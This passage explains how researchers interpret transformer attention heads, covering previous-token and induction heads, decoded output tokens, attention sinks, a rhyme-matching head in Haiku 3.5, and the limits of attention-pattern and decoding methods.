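L4H7 and L4H11 overlap strongly with the keys of many later heads. L4H11 is a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Its output can mark "Obama" as a word that followed "Barack", which lets a later induction head find "Obama" when "Barack" appears again. This information is about an earlier token, so there is no reason for it to resemble a prediction of the next word. The overlap only shows which connections are possible, and the model may not use all of them on a given text.

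Yamagiwa and colleagues also label each head with the ten tokens whose unembedding vectors fit best into the head's output directions. This method gives every head a label, whether or not the label is readable.

A head may also add nothing useful on a particular text. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something, and heads often attend to the first token. Elhelo and Geva placed their test words later in the prompt partly for this reason. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever comes after it. If every prompt starts with the same token and a head gives that token all its attention, the head writes the same vector every time, and its decoded list is the same regardless of the rest of the text.

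### Where the output is the least informative part

Some outputs are easy to read but leave out what is interesting about the head. In a poem, one head in Haiku 3.5 attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It then promotes a line break, which is simple copying. The head is unusual because it finds words that rhyme, and this happens entirely in the queries and keys. A decoded list with a line break at the top would be correct but would not show that the head matches rhymes.

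Luger and colleagues find that attention patterns are typically easier to understand in early heads than in middle ones. Decoded tokens mostly become clearer in later layers, at least until the last few. An early head whose decoded tokens look meaningless may therefore have an obvious attention pattern, and the reverse can be true of a late head. Surveys that use only attention patterns or only decoded tokens probably underestimate how many heads researchers can understand.

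Features can describe both sides of a head, including content that has no token. But someone still has to name the features, and the explanations cover individual examples. After identifying the head that attends between the parts of a year, Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this limit in its attention patterns or features. They chose their heads as case studies, so their results don't give a rate for the model as a whole.
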